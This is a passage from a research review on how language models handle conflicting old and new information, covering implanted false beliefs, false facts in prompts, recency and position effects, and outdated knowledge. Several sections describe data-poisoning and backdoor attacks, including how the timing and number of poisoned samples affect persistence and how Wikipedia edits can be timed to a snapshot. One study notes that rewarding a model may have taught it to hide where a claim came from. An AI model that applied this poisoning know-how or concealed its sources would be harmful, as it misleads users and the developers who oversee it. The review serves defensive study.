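*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume a model believes what they tried to implant, because it may be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by telling an unaltered model to pretend that a false claim was true. It gave false answers to ordinary questions, but much less often when told to scrutinise its reasoning or when a wrong answer would cause real harm. Even under those conditions, the fine-tuned models stuck to subtle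 false claims and false claims about earlier events, which suggests they weren't only pretending.

The method has limits beyond simple facts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as compatible with good behaviour. The training did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can develop when a model learns to reward hack.

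### Telling a model to distrust its latest lesson

*Believe It or Not* includes a direct test of whether a model can discount what it learned last. The researchers told each model, "You were just finetuned on something false," and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles instead of repeating what it had been taught. Belief in the false claims fell only slightly in the fine-tuned models, but it fell substantially in the models that had the claim in their prompt.

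For example, in August 2022 Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed abortion rights, with 59% against. In the synthetic documents, it passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the fine-tuned model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the model given the false result only in its prompt answered that it had been defeated.

A small drop isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose a model has 10,000 beliefs and learns that one of them is a recent falsehood. If it can't tell which beliefs are recent, each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the false one. If it can narrow the recent ones down to ten, the chance for each of those is 1 in 10, and it should doubt them much more. The warning is therefore useful only to a model that can tell which beliefs it learned recently, and the models that reported which stage an alias came from needed special training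 to do so. Still, the question about the Kansas vote came straight after the warning, and a person in the model's place would probably have guessed that the two were connected.

The documents themselves could have given the models other grounds for suspicion. When the researchers asked the original Llama model how realistic the documents looked, it rated those on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as copies that carried an explicit warning. Training on them still changed its answers. It also made the models worse at recognising the documents as synthetic. The fine-tuned models rated documents on the subject they were trained on as more realistic than the original model had, and for some plausible claims, including the one about Kansas, they rated them as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

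Knowing about the method didn't protect the models either. The researchers trained some of them on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document fine-tuning, then used the method on them, and it instilled the false claims just as well.

One change did prevent the model from believing the false claim. The researchers trained it on conversations instead of documents, and began each one with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model gave the true answers, apparently because it had learned to give the false ones only as part of a role. A developer can use this method for material already known to be false, but not for planted material that nobody has noticed.

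### False facts in the prompt

Fine-tuning a separate model for each false claim is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any claim in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, putting each document's claim in the marked part, and then tested the model with new claims.

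A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after 10,000. When the original model acted on a false claim, it almost always cited the source. The trained model often presented the claim as its own knowledge and invented authorities to support it. In one response it dismissed the true account as outdated, although the facts hadn't changed. A model can therefore defend a claim as more recent without having compared the dates of the two accounts.

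These beliefs were weaker than beliefs from fine-tuning on each claim separately. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the model gave up the claim more often than a model fine-tuned on that claim alone.

This method worked especially poorly for false claims about events after the cutoff, although these were the hardest false claims for the strict probes to detect after ordinary fine-tuning. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no earlier knowledge of such events, so it attributes what it reads to the prompt. Unlike a training document, the prompt is still available when the model answers, so the model can name it as the source.

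The researchers then rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the prompt. This raised the scores on several tests, but the researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned only to hide its source. However, a separate method that translates internal activity into words produced fewer words like "false" and "wrong" for the trained model than for the original.

Implanting a false claim can also affect a model's other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger found that models fine-tuned on one false claim became worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, while the single model trained on many claims kept most of this ability. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* reports that such training also makes true and false statements in general harder to separate with a simple classifier.

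### Early and late poisoning

*Poisoning* training data means planting harmful material in it. Most research on the timing of poisoning concerns *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data. About the same number affected models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

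The researchers compared placing poisoned samples at the beginning of fine-tuning, at the end, and evenly throughout. Early samples had little lasting effect, because later training on clean data largely removed the backdoor. Late samples were very effective if there were at least 100 of them, but spreading the samples evenly worked even better than placing them at the end.

The pattern did not hold for small numbers of poisoned samples. Twenty were enough to create a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not at the end. The clean training in between must have made the behaviour harder to learn without completely removing it from models that had already learned it. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Fewer poisoned samples were needed at the end when the data contained 1,000 clean samples instead of 10,000.

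The timing of poisoned data within pretraining made no clear difference. The researchers took copies of one model from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and just before the end, and trained each on the same poisoned data with the same step size. All three learned the backdoor about equally fast. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

Later clean training might remove a false belief faster than a backdoor, provided that the training covers the same subject. Ordinary documents contradict a false claim about who heads a company, whereas clean data without the trigger don't contradict a backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested false beliefs directly by planting wrong comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas, at random positions in pretraining data. After two rounds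 of clean fine-tuning, the models still favoured the false answers more often than models trained without the poisoned data.

The same fine-tuning did remove the measurable effect of a backdoor meant to make the models answer harmful requests. It included examples of safe behaviour, which directly opposed the backdoor, but it was not designed to correct the comparisons. This fits the idea that later training mainly removes what it contradicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to learn the harmful behaviour properly.

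### Edits timed to a snapshot

Vandalism timed to the copying of a database is a risk with Wikidata, and it can also get into training data because developers often train on published snapshots of Wikipedia. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could make malicious edits to a page just before it was copied into the snapshot. By a conservative estimate, an attacker could have changed 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. In one open dataset that drew 4.3% of its text from Wikipedia, that would be just under 0.3% of the total.

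The attack works because the snapshot keeps whichever version of a page is newest when the snapshot is taken. The false text doesn't have to come late in training, and shuffling may well put it near the beginning.

In 2025 Souly and colleagues still cited this work as evidence that attackers could feasibly tamper with training data from the web. But the 6.5% measures how much attackers could have altered when Carlini and colleagues studied the snapshots, not how much false text got in or how exposed the snapshots are now. Developers could reduce the risk by copying only text that has survived for, say, two weeks, but they would also miss the last two weeks of genuine news, such as the appointment of a company's new head.

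### Why a model can't simply distrust late training

Developers' own corrections also arrive late in training. If a model learned in pretraining that A heads a company and B has since taken over, the developer may fine-tune it on documents that name B. This uses the same training process as implanting a false claim about Dustin Johnson. A model that resisted all late training would therefore resist corrections as well as false claims.

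Suppose 1,000 late lessons contradict something a model learned earlier. Of these, 950 are true and 50 are planted falsehoods. Suppose also that a check passes 90% of the true lessons and 10% of the planted ones.

| Policy | True lessons accepted | Plants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 950 | 50 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 |
| Accept what passes the check | 855 | 5 |

Accepting everything gives the model far more true beliefs than rejecting everything, but one of the 50 plants might do more damage than hundreds of outdated facts. The check blocks most of the plants but also blocks 95 true lessons. As with the comparison of q and h for two reports, the best policy depends on how common plants are, which forgers can change once they know the policy.

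The models in *Believe It or Not* kept their false beliefs after being told that their latest training was false. This is less worrying than it may seem, because if a model gave up what it had learned most recently whenever a prompt called it false, any user could undo a developer's genuine correction with one sentence.

When a simulated web search returned a detailed, true account, the fine-tuned models' belief in the false claim fell sharply. When the search returned the false account to the original model, which had never been trained on it, that model shifted about as far towards the falsehood for most kinds of claim. So the models were responding to authoritative-looking text in the prompt, whether it was true or false.

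### Separating corrections from plants

A developer can look for a difference in where the material came from. Models adopted the claims in synthetic documents just as readily whatever sources the documents cited, so the developer would have to check provenance before training, for example by recording who supplied each file and using only files from trusted suppliers. But a familiar supplier isn't always safe. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

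Independent support is harder to fake than a large number of documents. All 40,000 documents about a false claim elaborated a single description, so together they deserved no more weight than one report. But the number of documents strongly affected the models, which usually began to believe a claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For the more plausible claims, a smaller set repeated many times worked nearly as well as a larger one. More varied documents made the models use the claim more in indirect reasoning, although the documents still had only one independent source.

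Shared mistakes can reveal a common origin, as Dong and colleagues found with websites that copied from one another. The false account of the Kansas vote mentions a Camden County, which Kansas doesn't have, and the fine-tuned model repeated the name. If many supposedly independent articles mentioned that county, a developer would have good reason to suspect that they had a common source, but a more careful forger would avoid such mistakes or vary them.

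Another possible check is whether a new claim fits what the model has already learned. Egregious claims are fragile, which suggests that models already apply something like this, but it mostly stops falsehoods that an attacker doesn't need. It can also count against true claims, as when the original model found the fall of the Assad government less plausible than the false report that it hadn't happened. Contradictions with other facts didn't help much either, because the fine-tuned models often explained them away with vague remarks about the need for nuance.

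Late training can also leave detectable traces in a model's activations. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, 20 of them on false facts. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations on the first few words. When they translated this difference into words, many were related to the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's activations made the model write text resembling its training documents.

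The researchers then gave these results to a second AI system and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. Compared with a system that could only chat with the models, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. In *Believe It or Not*, models asked whether they had any surprising beliefs often stated the implanted claim, apparently because the synthetic documents used so many words expressing surprise.

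Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these traces, though the model sometimes then learned the intended material less well. They think the traces arise because all the training examples share a subject. If an attacker's false documents were scattered through a large, varied dataset, the unrelated text around them would have the same effect without any extra effort from the attacker.

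The traces also show only what subject a model was trained on, not whether the material was true. For one model trained on false claims about baking, the AI system correctly inferred that the training had covered technical cooking, but its description scored only three out of five. Training on accurate baking advice would presumably have left similar traces. A developer who discovers that a model's last round of training concerned the head of a company would still need to check who runs the company.

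## Prompt experiments: position, dates and sources

A claim in a prompt can be more recent because it appears later in the text or because it has a later date, and these two kinds of recency are easy to confuse.

By the rule for two reports, a later date should count for more when the fact is more likely to have changed between the two dates. Suppose that one report dates from 1980 and a conflicting one from 2025, and that both had a reliability of 90% when they were written:

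| Chance of change per year | Odds that the 2025 report is right rather than the 1980 one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 10% | about 1,100 to 1 |

The dates are the same in every row, but a model should ignore them in the first row and rely on them almost completely in the last. A model that gives a later date the same weight for every question will misjudge some of these cases.

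### Hundreds of values for one item

In a log where each entry replaces an earlier one, position is a good guide to which value is current. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 language models on lists of this kind. Each list covered 46 categories, such as visual art and musical instruments. One line might set visual art to "impressionism" and a later line change it to "baroque". Each category received between 3 and 300 values, and lines about different categories alternated. The researchers then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. They used the same lists for both questions, so any difference in accuracy can't be due to the lists.

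With three values per category, the models' average accuracy was about 94% for both the first value and the latest. Accuracy on the first value was still 96% with 50 values per category, but fell to 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Accuracy on the latest value was 3% with 300.

The question asked for the latest value, so the recency rule was certain to give the right answer. The models failed because they had trouble finding that value, so their failure doesn't show that they distrusted new information.

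In 56% of the wrong answers about the latest value, the model gave an older value from the same category. In most of the others it gave no value, and it almost never invented one. When each category had three values, the older values it gave came mainly from the start of the list. In longer lists they came from throughout, so the paper's title describes short lists better than long ones.

The models differed widely. Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's accuracy across all list lengths in a score with a maximum of about 188:

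| Model | Score for first values | Score for latest values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest values. Model size accounted for about half of the variation in first-value scores but almost none of the variation in latest-value scores. A model would score 22.0, as o1 did, if it were always right with three values per category and always wrong with ten or more. That score is odd for o1, which could name the first of 300 values perfectly, and something other than confusion between values may have contributed to it.

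Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, also found that models mistakenly answer with old values, but in their tests these were mostly recent ones. When Qwen2.5-7B tracked a single item, 331 of its 333 errors were old values of that item. When GPT-4o had to ignore 64 old values, it made seven errors, and each was one of the two values just before the current one. Chattaraj and Raj's models had to track 46 categories at once, which may be why their errors had a different pattern.

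Some newer models can now solve the simple version of the problem. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. But Guo and colleagues also wrote logs of 2,048 operations, some of which moved parcels between storage slots, and asked what a slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt simply listed the final contents. A model can't answer these questions by finding the last line that mentions a slot, because that line may refer to contents that depend on many earlier moves.

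Guo and colleagues explain the simple errors through *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of a prompt contributes to the next word. Old values compete with the current one for these weights:

share of the current value = its weight / (its weight + total weight of the old values)

If the current value has ten times the weight of each old value, its share of the total weight is 91% with one old value, 50% with ten and 9% with a hundred. The share falls only because there are more old values, even though a hundred replaced values are no better evidence about the present than one.

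A model that gives an old value may still encode the current one. When Qwen and Llama models gave an old value, a linear probe on their activations still assigned the current value an average probability of more than 80%. Shifting attention towards the current value raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 42% to 89%. However, this required a separate program to identify the current value first, and a developer with such a program could simply add a reminder to the prompt. A reminder raised the same model's accuracy to only 65%, but it worked better than shifting attention for the Qwen and Mistral models.

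### Early or late evidence

Retrieval tasks usually involve separate documents, and their order doesn't show which is older. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and web paragraphs arguing for each answer. The paragraphs had no dates or source labels. When Llama-3.1-70B read one paragraph on each side, it was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the paragraph supporting that answer came first.

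This early advantage is much smaller than the one in the long lists. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger early advantage when models summarised documents about different people or things with the same name. The first document accounted for 69% of the measured influence on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries. There were about three documents per question, so an even share would have been about a third.

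Other tests have found a late advantage in some models. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), ChatGPT tended to favour evidence that came first, PaLM2 and Llama2-7B leaned towards later evidence, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to order. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) compared three sizes of Llama 2 on questions with 20 documents each. The smallest model did best when the answer was near the end. The two larger ones did well when it was near either end and worse when it was in the middle, which doesn't support the idea that larger models favour later evidence.

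The tasks also measure different things. When only one of 20 documents contains the answer, its position affects whether the model finds it. Naphade's paragraphs contradict each other and sometimes the model's original opinion, so position affects which side the model takes. In the lists, hundreds of nearly identical lines give different possible answers to the same question.

Two separate influences may affect all of them. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, links the late advantage to training on tasks that need recently read material. It suggests that the early advantage comes largely from designing models to process text from left to right. A model without this constraint showed no early advantage. The balance between the two influences could easily differ across models and tasks.

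Neither preference is justified when the order is arbitrary, as it was in Naphade's test, which used the same paragraphs in both orders. A real search engine puts the pages it rates highest first, so a slight preference for early results might sometimes help, but for reasons unrelated to when the pages were written.

Users may not notice that order has influenced an answer. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a test with two conflicting statements in a text of about 1,000 words. The models almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. The researchers had told the models to give only a name, but the models still didn't mention most conflicts after that instruction was removed.

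### Dates on unchanged text

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) varied position and date separately. They gave seven open models a series of measurements and a written summary that pointed to opposite predictions about a risk level. In one test, the two sources covered different periods, and the one covering the later period was always right. The models usually followed that source, more often when it also came later in the prompt. The results showed no steady trend with model size.

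In another test, the sources covered the same period, but one was missing half its values or had a note that its data were incomplete or corrupted. The models relied less on this information than on the dates. Following the dates was reasonable here, because the next measurement depends most on the latest ones. But no test compared a newer, unreliable source with an older, reliable one, so the results don't show how the models would weigh recency against reliability.

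Dates are harder for models to use when interpreting them requires reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested seven models on 960 conflicts over time, most of which required several steps of reasoning. The best model, GPT-5, answered 68% correctly.

*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an invented date changes how a model judges the same text. Seven models ranked 100 passages by relevance to a search query. The researchers then added a publication date to each passage, from 1926 for the top one to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the models rank them again. The average date of the top ten passages became later in every model, by 0.8 to 4.8 years.

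These shifts are weaker evidence than they look, because the top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any change in which passages made the top ten had to bring in newer ones. Replacing just the tenth passage with the 58th would make the top ten's average date 4.8 years later. The researchers report no comparison in which all passages had the same date, which would have shown how much the rankings change for other reasons.

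A second experiment was more direct. Four models chose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. The table shows how often the models switched:

| Model | All pairs | Highly relevant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 21% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 13% |
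| Qwen2.5 72B | 9% | 11% |

Some of these switches may also have had other causes, since a small change to the prompt can reverse a close decision. Giving the newer date to the passage the model had already chosen would have shown how many switches had other causes.

A switch can be correct even when the date caused it. If two passages are equally good and the query is about who runs a company, the one from 2025 is the better choice. The date should make no difference only if the answer can't have changed and the date is no evidence of quality. A newer article on an ancient battle, for example, might draw on better research. Fang and colleagues did not separate queries whose answers change from those whose answers don't, so we can't tell from their results how many of the switches were errors.

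A date's usefulness also depends on what it records. Fang and colleagues point out that most updates to web pages are minor, such as fixing a typo, but still reset the "last updated" date. A page with today's date may therefore contain a claim that nobody has checked for ten years.

### Whether a fact can change

To use a date well, a model has to consider how likely the fact is to change. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested whether models do this, using the WikiRecentChanges dataset. It contains 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, such as which team an athlete plays for, and a similar number of stable ones, such as birthplaces. Nearly all the models they tested had training data that ended before 2025. For each fact, the researchers generated a short true passage and a plausible false one. They gave the model one of the two and asked it to decide critically whether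 to rely on the passage or its own memory.

Two combinations matter most. If a passage gives a new birthplace for somebody whose birthplace the model knows, the model should be suspicious, because birthplaces don't change. If a passage from 2025 names an athlete's new team, the model has good reason to accept it. The table shows how often six models gave the answer in the passage:

| Model | False passage, stable fact | True passage, changed fact |
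|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 94.0% | 83.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 91.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 76.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 63.7% |

Only the largest model gave the passage's answer more often when the fact had really changed. The columns compare different passages as well as different facts, but the results are much the same for false passages alone. After allowing for other reasons a model might give the same answer, Wallat and colleagues found that models accepted false passages about equally often whether or not the fact could change.

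Without a passage, these models correctly answered only about a third to just over half of the questions about stable facts, such as where somebody was born, so they may have accepted plausible passages because they had no correct answer to set against them. But Wallat and colleagues found that models accepted passages about as often when they could give the original answer as when they couldn't.

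The models did distinguish the two kinds of fact in their written reasoning. In 3% to 36% of their answers about changed facts, they resolved the conflict by considering whether that kind of fact can change. They did so in at most 1.3% of their answers about stable facts. So they sometimes reasoned that athletes change teams, but hardly ever that a new birthplace must be wrong because birthplaces don't change.

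The researchers then used another model to check separate steps of the reasoning. Qwen-3-8B detected only 17% of the conflicts between false passages and stable facts, although it could answer half of the questions in that sample correctly. GPT-OSS-120B detected 42%. GPT-OSS-120B also correctly classified whether the fact could change in 79% of cases, but used that classification in only 3.5%.

Telling the models to pay special attention to whether an answer changes over time helped with changed facts but not with stable ones. With this instruction and the current date, GPT-OSS-120B referred to changeability in about 60% of its answers about changed facts, up from 20%, and its accuracy on them rose from 64% to 75%. It still accepted 57.5% of the false passages about stable facts. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on changed facts rose from 52% to 72%, but it accepted slightly more false claims about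 stable ones. For these two models, the instruction worked more like general encouragement to accept new information than a way to judge it by how likely the fact was to have changed.

The date of the passage did not have the expected effect on reasoning either. When the researchers labelled passages about changed facts as coming from 2025, Qwen-3-8B reasoned about changeability in 11% of its answers, compared with 27% when the label was 2023. Because 2025 is after the end of the training data, that label should have prompted more of this reasoning. It may have made the passage seem current enough to accept without further thought, but the researchers did not test this.

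### Credible sources and repeated claims

A source's reliability should count as well as its date. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models two tables, each attributed to an invented source, that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organisation. Most models ranked government bodies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, although popularity is at best a rough guide to accuracy.

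The researchers then set one government source against social media and added support for the social media version in three ways. The table shows how far each one moved the models' preference on average:

| Support for the social media version | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two accounts | 33.9 |
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.0 |
| One table, with both accounts named as its sources | 6.2 |

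Repeating one account's table was enough to make the models prefer it to the government's, even though repetition adds no evidence. Naming a second account, which could add evidence, had little effect.

Repetition can sway a model even when the wording varies. Naphade gave models up to ten documents that all opposed their original answers. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer in 63% of cases when the documents were distinct, and in 70% when they were paraphrases of a single document. Distinct documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Repetition had less influence when the model had already read a document on each side.

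Asking the model which document mattered most does not reliably detect this. On only 26% of questions, Llama-3.1-70B named the document whose removal would change its answer most.

Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of sources and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect of repetition but usually did not restore the original ranking of sources. Fine-tuning one small model to give the same answer with and without repeated tables worked better. This fine-tuning, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repeating an unattributed claim by 79%, and the model kept most of its preference for government sources.

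The documents in this experiment carried no dates, so it can't show whether a recent date would have strengthened the repeated claim. Someone planting a false claim in search results could publish several paraphrases of it and put today's date on each.

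## What released models do with outdated and newer facts

Outsiders don't know what data most released models were trained on, let alone in what order, so they can only test the finished model's answers or examine its internal activity. Such studies show that a model can store both an old fact and its replacement, and that a small change to the question can change which one it gives.

### Two names for one post

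Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected from Wikidata 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and sports coaches. Each outgoing holder had served for at least 180 days, long enough for their name to appear in texts. The researchers tested four *base models*, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned to follow instructions. For questions such as "Who is the chief executive of this company?", they compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new names, averaged per token so that long names weren't at a disadvantage.

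The older name scored higher in 53% to 54% of cases, which is close to chance. This is not quite an error rate, because a post that changed hands several times contributes one pair of names for each change, and the newer name in a pair may itself be long out of date. When neither person holds the post today, the model's preference between them matters little for identifying the current holder.

A model may favour the older name because it never learned the newer one, or because it learned both but assigns the older one a higher probability. To tell these cases apart, the researchers repeated the question with a date from the new holder's term, as in "As of 2021, who was the chief executive?" If the newer name still had an average log probability below −3 per token (a probability of about 5%), they treated the newer fact as missing. Among the remaining cases, they counted a conflict when the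 model favoured the older name without the date and the newer name with it. They then tested the conflicts with two other prompts, one that put a short date before the original question and one that told the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact.

| Model | Newer fact recoverable | Conflicts among those | Conflicts resolved by a date | Conflicts resolved by asking for the current fact |
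|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

Conflicts in this sense explain only a small part of the preference for older names. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the older name in roughly 4,700 cases, and about one in eight of these (596) were conflicts. In the others, the newer name failed the 5% test or still scored lower than the older one when the question included a date.

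Passing the 5% test is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it sounds, because the rest of a name is often easy to guess from its first part. A four-token name could pass even if the model gave the first token a probability of 1 in 8,000, as long as the other three were likely enough. With stricter and looser thresholds, Llama's conflict rate ranged from 14% to 9%.

The short date succeeds partly because of how a conflict is defined. A conflict is a case in which one dated question brings out the newer name, so a second dated question should usually do the same. The short date failed to do so in 19% to 39% of cases, which suggests that many of these preferences were close to a tie. Even a random change to the model's activations, equal in size to a targeted change the researchers were testing, moved 18% to 31% of the conflicts to the newer name.

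To find where the date has its effect, Hossain and colleagues used *activation patching*. Like Zhao and Zhu, they copied a model's internal state from one run into another, here from the dated question into the undated one, one layer at a time. At the most effective layer, this switched the preference to the newer name in 72% to 85% of cases. Several neighbouring upper layers worked almost as well, while early layers had almost no effect. Because the copied state already reflects the date, the experiment shows where the model chooses between the names but not why it prefers the older one by default.

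In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) give more direct evidence that a model stores several answers. They used only facts for which the model gave different, correct answers for at least two years, such as Ronaldo's club in 2010 (Real Madrid) and 2020 (Juventus). They then copied the internal state at the subject's name from a question about one year into the same question about another year. The first year's answer became more probable and the second year's less probable, while the probabilities of other years' answers barely changed. The year in the question therefore selects one of several stored answers.

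### Why the older name might win

Hossain and colleagues suggest, as Fabre and colleagues did for shuffled training, that older facts have an advantage because they have appeared in more training text. If A ran a company from 2008 to 2019 and B then took over, a model trained in 2021 has seen twelve years of articles naming A as the company's head and only two years of articles naming B. Hossain and colleagues tested this idea only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. They did not compare how often each name appeared in the training data, and they left studying partly trained copies of a model for later work. The four models also differ in their training data and cutoff dates, so a difference between them could have many causes.

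Other results are ambiguous. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, which left the new holders little time to accumulate mentions. But of the 1,287 cases that were conflicts for at least one model, only six were conflicts for all four. Models trained on similar web text should have shared more conflicts if the number of web mentions were the main cause, although the models also differed in how many of the newer facts they had learned.

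In a finished model, it is hard to separate the effects of a text's date, the number of texts that make the same claim, and when in training they appeared. Texts naming the new holder have later dates and are usually fewer, and nobody outside the developer knows when in training they appeared. A preference for A could come from the number of articles about A, or from an old page that appeared near the end of training. A preference for B could come from a late training stage that included recent news, or from B being more famous. All of these could happen without the model treating dates as evidence.

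With a model whose training data are public, researchers could separate the effect of date from that of frequency by selecting changes for which both names appear equally often. To isolate the effect of training order, they would have to control the order themselves, as in the experiments with chronological training. The office-holder test also includes only changes that really happened, so a model that always favored the later claim and one that carefully weighed its sources would both choose B. The test therefore can't distinguish between them or show how a model would respond to false data introduced late in training.

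### The current year, stated and implied

When a question gives no date, the model has to assume what the current date is. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two methods to measure which year a model treats as current. The first used verb tense: a model will probably continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". The implicit current year is the first one for which present and future forms are more probable than past ones. The second method was to ask the model for the current year directly.

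Across 13 base models, the implicit year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. An earlier method, based on how well a model predicts texts from different periods, was off by 2.7 years. In two OLMo 2 models, the implicit year was 2021 or 2022 after the first stage of pretraining and 2023 or 2024 after the second. Counts of how years and tenses occurred together in the two stages' data shifted in the same direction.

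The year a model gives as the current one comes from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models gave different years in response to different prompts, with averages between 2011 and 2016, although their data ended in 2023. After fine-tuning, they gave 2023 every time. A model fine-tuned on the same data with 200 added to every year gave 2223.

The two years can also differ when a developer tries to update them. The researchers used a *system prompt*, an instruction that comes before the user's text, to tell a small OLMo 2 model that the current year was some year between 1900 and 2250. They had fine-tuned the model with similar prompts. It stated the target year correctly for 94.6% of the 351 years, but its verb tenses matched the target for only 1.7%, and its implicit year always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Qwen3.5-27B, the most successful of the other models, always stated the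 target year correctly and matched it in its tenses 53% of the time.

Most of these target years were decades from the real one, whereas a developer usually needs to move a model forward by only a year or two. But even a small shift did not work reliably. When the system prompt gave the year as 2017, the small model's tenses implied 2020.

An error about the present matters because the survival probability of a fact depends on its age:

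survival probability = (1 − h)^t

Here h is the hazard rate per year and t is the number of years since the fact's reference time. Suppose a model learned from a 2021 report with a reliability of 0.95 that A heads a company, and that such posts change hands with a probability of 10% a year. A page about the present, with a reliability of 0.7, now names B. The rule for two reports compares 0.7 with s, the probability that the older report was right and still is:

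| Year the model assumes | Survival probability | s | Better-supported name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.81 | 0.77 | A |
| 2026 | 0.59 | 0.56 | B |

If the year is 2026, a model that uses 2023 as the current year will wrongly keep A, even if its hazard rate and its assessments of both sources are correct. The same mistake would make the model too confident that a report dated 2024 is still true, but it wouldn't affect a choice between that report and one dated 2021, because the time between them is known.

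Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test which of the two years, if either, a model uses to judge whether a fact is out of date. In the office-holder study, asking for the "current" fact resolved far fewer conflicts than supplying a date. This could be because the models had no firm estimate of the present date, or because base models follow instructions poorly.

### Predicting which facts have gone out of date

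A model can't know about changes after its training data ends, but it may have learned which facts are likely to change. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in six instruction-tuned models. Their 3,511 questions were about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. For each model, they trained a linear probe on its activations to predict whether the answer had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026, then tested the probe on facts left out of its training.

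The probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93, while methods based on a model's confidence or on signs that its answer was correct averaged 0.49 to 0.56. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen fact that changed gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Models often give outdated names with high confidence. In almost a third of one group of outdated answers, the model was more certain than it was for a typical correct answer.

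A much simpler method used no model at all. The researchers counted how often each post had changed hands before the cutoff and calculated the chance of another change since:

chance of change = 1 − exp(−rate × years since the cutoff)

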